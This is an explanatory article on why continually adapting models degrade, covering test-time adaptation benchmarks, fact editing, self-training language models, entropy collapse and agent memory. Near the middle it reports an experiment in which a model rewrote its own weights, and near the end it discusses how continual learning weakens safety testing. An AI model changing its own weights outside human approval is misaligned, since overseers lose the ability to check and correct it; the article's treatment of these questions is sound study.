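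A method can also help at first and do harm later. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) found that as networks adapted with Tent, their internal features for the new images first moved close to those of training images from the same class. Later the features drifted away and accuracy fell.

### A test with 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built the first benchmark long enough to follow this decline properly. In Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), every image has two kinds of corruption, and one slowly fades as the other grows. The researchers chose mixtures that would keep an unadapted 50-layer residual network at about 34% accuracy on the easy level, 17% on the medium level and 2% on the hard level. Each level has three speeds of change and three orders of corruption, which makes 27 runs of 7.5 million images each.

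They counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model. Besides Tent, they tested several methods designed to be more stable:

- **ETA** learns only from confident predictions that differ from the average of earlier ones.
- **EATA** adds a penalty for moving weights away from their original values.
- **CoTTA** trains the model to match a "teacher", a slowly moving average of its own past weights, and restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.
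- **RDumb**, the researchers' own baseline, is ETA with all the weights reset to their original values every 1,000 steps. Unlike the resets that restore plasticity by drawing random weights, these bring back a trained model.

The table shows average accuracy over whole runs, in per cent. The older benchmark joins the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C into a single stream of 750,000 images.

| Method | Older benchmark | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
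|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculated statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Recalculating the normalisation statistics never caused a collapse, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Collapse comes from the learned changes, which accumulate across batches.

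Tent's instability was already visible on the older benchmark, but ETA looked stable there, and CoTTA was declining but still ahead of the unadapted model when the stream ended. Press and colleagues blame the benchmark's short length and the large differences in difficulty between its corruptions, which obscure a gradual decline. But length can't fully explain ETA's result. If ETA had kept even 28% accuracy for 750,000 images, a tenth of a CCC run, its average on the medium level would have been at least 2.8%. Its actual average was lower, so it must have collapsed sooner, and the mixed corruptions were probably also harder for it.

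EATA was the only earlier learning method that did not collapse on any of the three levels, but its success depended on the network. With a vision Transformer, it beat the unadapted model on the older benchmark (44.4% against 40.1%) but did worse than it on the medium level of CCC (38.5% against 42.0%), where RDumb reached 50.2%. Strengthening EATA's penalty lowered its accuracy further, to 16.5% at twice the usual strength.

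Tests on small images are a poor guide to these failures. Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse even after 100 million damaged CIFAR-10 images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) also reports no collapse on CIFAR-10, but its stream had only 256 batches, about a quarter of the interval between RDumb's resets. But in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated a similar CIFAR-10 sequence 20 times, and Tent's accuracy averaged 20.1%, compared with 56.5% without adaptation. Different networks or learning rates may explain the conflict.

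### When to reset

RDumb loses little accuracy from its resets because ETA learns fast. In tests on separate kinds of image damage, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on those kinds of damage was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

Resetting on a fixed schedule can still discard useful learning or come too late. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its recent average. On nine medium-level streams of a million images each, this raised average accuracy from 41.6% to 44.2%. Most of the gain came where the corruptions changed fastest (43.1% against 37.4%), and at the slowest speed the gain was only half a percentage point. The reported result uses the best of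 the thresholds Mishra compared on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes resetting the model when its predictions concentrate on fewer classes than usual, a more direct sign of collapse. The method resets only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. Adding it to ROID, an existing method, raised accuracy on the hard level from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets on a fixed schedule.

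However, scores from different laboratories are not interchangeable. When Lim and colleagues reran EATA on the hard level, it collapsed and scored 0.8%, whereas Press and colleagues had reported 8.7%. ETA scored 19.0% on the medium level instead of 1.1%.

Resetting to the original model helps little, whatever the timing, if that model is badly wrong about the current images. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that such a reset can do harm. In one of Press and colleagues' tests on the hard level, with a Swin Transformer, even RDumb scored slightly below the unadapted network (8.0% against 9.3%).

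### Is the decline a loss of plasticity?

In *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that these models collapse because they lose plasticity. As evidence, they show that a model without resets falls further and further behind a copy that is periodically reset to its original weights. They also found that accuracy dropped when "label flips", changes in the predicted class from one update to the next, began to fluctuate.

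Their remedy uses those fluctuations to decide when to apply

new weight = 0.2 × current weight + 0.75 × original weight

This resembles Shrink and Perturb but uses the original weights instead of random noise. It scored 42.2% on the medium level of CCC, against 38.9% for RDumb. Better timing may account for much of the gain, since on a smaller sample mixing the weights scored only half a point higher than a full reset (46.6% against 46.1%).

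The comparison with a reset copy does not establish a loss of plasticity, because a model that labels every dog a cat may be learning well from wrong labels. A probe task with correct labels would show whether it can still learn, but neither this study nor its 2026 follow-up reports one. The follow-up, *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation*, by Wang, Tong and colleagues, reached 43.7% with a modified version of the method. It mostly uses the term "long-term performance" in place of "plasticity".

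Some indirect evidence suggests damage to the networks. Sójka and colleagues found that the effective rank of a model's features fell sharply when the model collapsed. Effective rank also fell sharply in some networks that lost plasticity while training on correct labels. But a model's features may become less diverse because it has learned to give every image the same answer.

### Lasting without resets

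CoTTA's teacher was meant to provide steadier answers than the model being trained, which researchers call the student. After each update, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

new teacher weight = 0.999 × old teacher weight + 0.001 × student weight

The share of the teacher that comes directly from the original weights shrinks to 37% after 1,000 updates and to less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and their mistakes carry over to the next student. Sójka and colleagues conclude that a moving teacher only delays collapse. With a teacher that moved ten times more slowly, CoTTA did well over 20 repetitions of the ImageNet-C sequence but fell far behind by the hundredth.

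The proposed alternative is to freeze the teacher. The student can still learn something new, because the two networks see differently altered versions of each picture and the student must give consistent answers despite the alterations. On CCC, CoTTA's training objective without its other safeguards gave 27.2% accuracy with a frozen teacher and 1.6% with a moving one. The unadapted model scored 16.8%.

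They then froze the teachers in four existing methods and tested each method on five long streams with two batch sizes. The original versions ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 cases, and the frozen versions did so in three. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) reports a similar benefit in language models that train on their own text. Using a frozen copy to generate the text removed over 98% of the damage.

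A frozen teacher also limits the student's accuracy. Over 20 repetitions of the ImageNet-C sequence, freezing the teacher reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. On CCC with batches of 64, all four methods with frozen teachers scored between 16.3% and 26.3%, less than the 27.3% from recalculating the normalisation statistics alone. RDumb scored 37.0% in the same comparison. Freezing the teacher makes collapse much less likely but may leave little benefit from learning.

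ROID offers a better compromise in some settings. It continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones, so it never needs an abrupt reset. In tests by Lim and colleagues, a residual network with ROID scored 49.9%, 40.5% and 12.5% on the three levels of CCC, well above the unadapted model on every level. With a vision Transformer, ROID averaged 14.3% on the hard level, just below the unadapted model's 14.8%, and its results varied widely between runs. None of the reset-free methods they tested on that Transformer stayed above the unadapted model on all three levels.

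### Models trained on earlier models' output

A similar loop can form when each model in a series trains on text or images that the previous one produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem, called model collapse, widely known. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

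Suppose a rare word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, and each model trains on 1,000 words sampled from its predecessor. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample. If it is missing and the new model copies the sample's word frequencies, neither that model nor its successors will ever produce the word. This can happen even if every model starts from fresh weights, so it does not require a network that has become worse at learning.

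*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse depends on replacing the old data. In its experiments, keeping the real data and adding each generation's output to them prevented collapse. The rare word in the example would stay in the training data permanently. The real data thus protect a series of models from collapse, as the original weights do for RDumb.

Researchers still disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even when real and generated data were mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. The two sides may partly mean different things by collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* is about errors that grow without limit, and a model can avoid those and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

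## What happens when a deployed language model keeps updating its weights or its memory?

The weights of large language models on sale in late 2026 stay fixed after release. Developers let agents save notes and read them later, and one wrong note can make an agent repeat the same mistake. In experiments, researchers have changed models' weights thousands of times in a row. Older methods ruined a model within a few hundred changes, while newer ones have kept models working through 10,000 or more, though sometimes with side effects that general tests miss.

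### What developers do now

Praising a chatbot's answer does not change the chatbot's weights. According to the publication Transformer, this is good for now, because hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its training. Some developers expect the technical problem of continual learning to be solved soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it may be "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

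In May 2026, Anthropic released "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and saved memory, looks for patterns and reorganises that memory (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). According to the news site The Decoder, it can read up to 100 sessions and builds a new memory while leaving the original intact. The model's weights don't change.

On 27 October 2026, Google Research publicised the "sleep" method of Behrouz and colleagues, which transfers recent knowledge into a model's weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set. Google has not announced a product that uses it.

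### Changing thousands of facts, one at a time

When a fact changes, such as who holds an office, developers can edit it into a model without fully retraining it. The most common methods treat some of the model's layers as lookup tables. Such a layer receives a key, which is a list of numbers representing the subject, and multiplies it by the layer's weights to produce a value that later layers turn into an answer. An edit adjusts the weights so that the same key produces a new value.

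Because keys overlap, an edit can also change other facts. Suppose a layer has weights of 2 and 5, and a fact with the key (1, 0) has a value of 2. Raising the first weight to 3 changes this value to 3, as intended. But it also raises the value of another fact, with the key (0.8, 0.6), from 4.6 to 5.4. One such change may be harmless, but thousands of them can add up.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared methods that treat earlier edits differently and proved limits on how much the weights can grow. The table omits the constants in those limits.

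| Treatment of earlier edits | Limit on weight growth after t edits | When performance fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | t | typically after a few hundred edits |
| Protects them from each new edit | 1 + ln t | after about 2,000 to 6,000 edits |
| Recalculates all edits jointly | constant | no collapse within 10,000 edits |

With the constants set to 1, the limits on the total change after 10,000 edits are 10,000 for a method that ignores earlier edits, about 10.2 for one that protects them, and 1 for the joint method. The first method can add an equally large change every time. The second makes each new change smaller, so the total grows slowly. The joint method, which Liu and colleagues developed, keeps the original weights and a running summary of the edits, and uses them to calculate the weights that a single joint edit of all the facts would have produced. The total change then behaves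 like an average of the edits instead of a sum.

The proofs assume that each correction stays below a fixed size, an assumption that may fail once a model is close to collapse. With one method that protects earlier edits, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, and the model's ability to classify the sentiment of sentences collapsed at the same time.

A model edited with the joint method can keep its score on a general test while many of its answers to unrelated prompts change. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. The model also gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edited facts. But it kept its original output on only 11.3% of unrelated prompts after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On a second set of facts, this last figure was 37.2%.

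Other methods have also largely preserved general performance through thousands of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that after 20,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's average score on six language tests was comparable to the unedited model's. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only the stored vectors for selected short word sequences, and after 5,000 edits its model kept over 96% of its original average score on six general tasks.

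Edits about a single subject can cause problems much sooner. In a test of such edits on Llama-3.1-8B, the method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% overall after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. A probable reason is that facts about the same subject have similar keys, which makes it hard for a layer to give them different values. So the number of edits that can be made before performance drops depends on their subject matter as well as on the method.

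In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the correct new answer. A model that learned from conversations with its users would first have to work out which statements were true.

### Models that write their own training material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model at MIT to prepare its own lessons. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

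1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications.
2. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit, using a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The model trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so that it writes better ones in future.

In tests of SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and only 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's own notes to the training data raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, the score reached 47.0%, slightly higher than the 46.3% achieved with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

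Those scores come from models that learned one passage each. To imitate continued use, Zweiger and colleagues also updated a model on eight passages in turn, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent forgetting. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the decline, because a model trained on self-edits for 200 passages together still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. As with factual edits, the same material seems to do less damage when the model learns it all at once.

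*STABLE* (2025) extends SEAL with a check that measures the effect of each self-edit, then accepts the edit, scales it down or rejects it. Google's sleep method instead stores new knowledge in separate parameters. Search Engine Journal reports that, in a test, a model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another and got almost no worse at the earlier ones.

A model can also change its weights directly, without training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, 2026) describes an experiment that gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, a set of graded mathematics answers and up to 20 chances to test a change. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that eight sessions produced three edits, and that the model withdrew its changes in the other five. The best edit raised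 accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show whether such gains could build up or whether repeated edits would damage the model. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every model produced this way.

### Long reinforcement-learning runs

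Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models before release, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. For a released model to keep learning from rewards, they would have to keep this training stable for much longer than usual.

The best-known obstacle is entropy collapse, in which the model's outputs lose their variety. Rewarding an answer makes it more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives and has less chance of finding a better one. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. For a choice between two tokens, this would mean the less likely token's probability fell from about 4.7% to 1.3%.

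This loss of variety is particularly harmful in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. In the example above, a group of 16 samples would include the rarer token just over half the time at first, but about a fifth of the time by the end.

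*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that sampling answers more randomly only delayed the collapse, because entropy kept falling throughout training. Its training method also penalises the model for moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. This penalty limits drift, but it increasingly holds back progress as the model improves. The method therefore resets the reference at intervals, replacing it with a recent copy of the model so that the model can keep improving from there. In test-time adaptation, by contrast, a reset returns the model itself to its original weights.

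*Long-MDR* (2026) treats a sustained fall in entropy as a sign of collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising, since a model should become more certain as it finds better answers. When the method detects a collapse, it restores the weights and the optimiser's state from before the collapse, then resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger reward for variety.

Other methods try to prevent the collapse by changing the training rule. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why GRPO tends to lose variety while two related algorithms partly preserve it. *STARE* (2026) changes how much certain tokens count in each update, and reports stable training for thousands of steps on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. So collapse within a few hundred steps is avoidable, but thousands of steps are still few for a system meant to learn indefinitely.

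Entropy collapse can occur without a loss of plasticity. Like the simulated ant whose exploration noise shrank, a language model may stop improving because its own answers no longer give it useful data. A probe task could distinguish this from a loss of plasticity. *Long-MDR*'s recovery does not show which cause was responsible, because the method restores old weights and changes the training settings at the same time.

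### How a saved mistake repeats itself

An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour by saving notes. At the start of a session, or when a note seems relevant, its software adds the note to the context, the text the model can use at that moment. If the note is wrong, the model may act on it, reach another wrong conclusion and save that too.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake in each task. Over 100 tasks, it makes the mistake once on average. But suppose the agent saves the mistake to memory as a fact the first time it occurs, then relies on that note in every later task. The expected number of affected tasks rises to about 37, even though the model is no more error-prone than before.

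Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) studies this problem partly through the video game Pokémon Red. The Hungarian news site Qubit gives a detailed account in *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). The agent, a version of Claude, had to cross a mountain from west to east. It wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it thought it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the mountain.

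The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same notes. The model compared them with the full log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, the agent went back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The two runs differed mainly in their notes, so this is good evidence that the wrong note caused the trouble, but it is a single case.

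### When more memory makes an agent worse

Keeping more notes can also hinder a model. In another part of Anthropic's study, an older model, Sonnet 3.7, played Pokémon for about 10,000 steps and filled 413 files with nearly a million characters. It won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Many of its notes described things that soon changed, and at one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. The newer Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model overall, and Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the comparison rests on one run per model.

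Tests that compare agents with and without memory are more informative. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites one in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while an agent that added notes without removing any scored 0.21, as did one that replaced each earlier note with the latest.

In Continual-ARC, agents solve small grid puzzles that later return in a slightly different form. Each wrong answer or request for an example uses part of a budget, so useful notes should help agents use less of it on the second attempt. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that the notes agents chose to save brought almost no benefit because they contained general advice. When researchers told the agents to save one working program per puzzle, the agents achieved between 17% and 62% of the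 budget savings possible with good notes.

Memory also seemed to replace some of the work agents did. At its lowest effort setting, one agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory on and 15.4 times with it off. The same agent solved 52% of returning puzzles when it retrieved a note naming the puzzle, and 81% when it did not. The difference in solve rates is weaker evidence of harm, since the agent may have written such notes mostly for difficult puzzles.

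Well-organised notes can help a model. In a test of 25 questions about company documents, a model that could search the documents met 53% of the grading criteria, and one that also had a wiki built from them met 61%. These figures come from *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR that summarises Anthropic's study. The wiki brought no clear benefit on another task that mostly required finding a single document, and building and maintaining it took extra computation.

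### Long tasks without learning

An agent can fail late in a long task even if it has learned nothing wrong. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. It may also use information less reliably when its context is very long.

An early test of this was Vending-Bench (2025), in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant activities from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the context filling up, so a shortage of memory does not explain them well. The models' weights never changed, which rules out loss of plasticity.

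Models have since become much better at long tasks. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that the best public models complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, around the time of Vending-Bench. The early breakdowns were therefore not an unavoidable result of acting for a long time. But METR's figure comes from separate tasks with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves after adding to the same notes for months.

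Researchers can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time:

- **Wrong notes.** A new session with the old notes fails, but one with corrected notes succeeds.
- **Long input.** The agent fails when its context contains a lot of harmless text, but succeeds on the same problem with a short context.
- **Repeated chances to err.** The error rate per step stays constant, so longer runs contain more errors.
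- **Weight updates.** The updated model fails where the original succeeds, even with the same notes and context.

Only a change in the weights can cause forgetting or loss of plasticity in the model itself. Wrong notes in its memory are also a kind of faulty learning, but developers can read, correct or delete them without retraining the model.

### Testing a model that will change

A pre-release test measures a model with its original weights and whatever notes the testers provide. If the weights change later, the result describes an earlier version. A 2026 opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint argues that such changes undermine current safety rules, which often use a model's size or the computation spent on training it as a guide to its abilities. A small model that kept learning could become dangerous without crossing a threshold for either.

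The article supports this with SEAL's results on abstract puzzles, where a model with a billion parameters went from solving none to over 70%. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, selected as ones the model could solve with suitable training. With a training recipe designed by people, the model solved all eight. The result shows that testing a frozen model can miss abilities that a little training brings out, but it doesn't show that small models can learn to match much larger ones.

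Fixed weights also make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Gabe Goodhart of IBM warns in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that a continually learning model could behave differently for different users, which would create security and consistency problems. Testing one copy would then reveal little about the others. Saved notes already cause a milder version of this problem, since two agents with identical weights can act differently if their notes differ.

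Developers can still test the learning process before release. They could feed copies of a model a long stream of realistic data, including false statements and attempts at manipulation, and test the copies at intervals for safety, retention of old knowledge and the ability to learn. This would expose methods that fail during the trial. It could not rule out damage from data that nobody thought to include, or a slower decline. For example, a fitted formula predicts that larger language models will lose plasticity only after trillions of tokens.

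Testing therefore has to continue after release, ideally before each update takes effect. The tests also need to cover particular answers and safety behaviour, because most of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated prompts changed while its general-knowledge score barely did. Keeping earlier weights and notes lets developers undo a bad update if someone notices it. If every user had a separate model that changed daily, people could not check each version by hand. Developers would have to rely on automatic tests or limit how far each copy could differ from the version they had examined.
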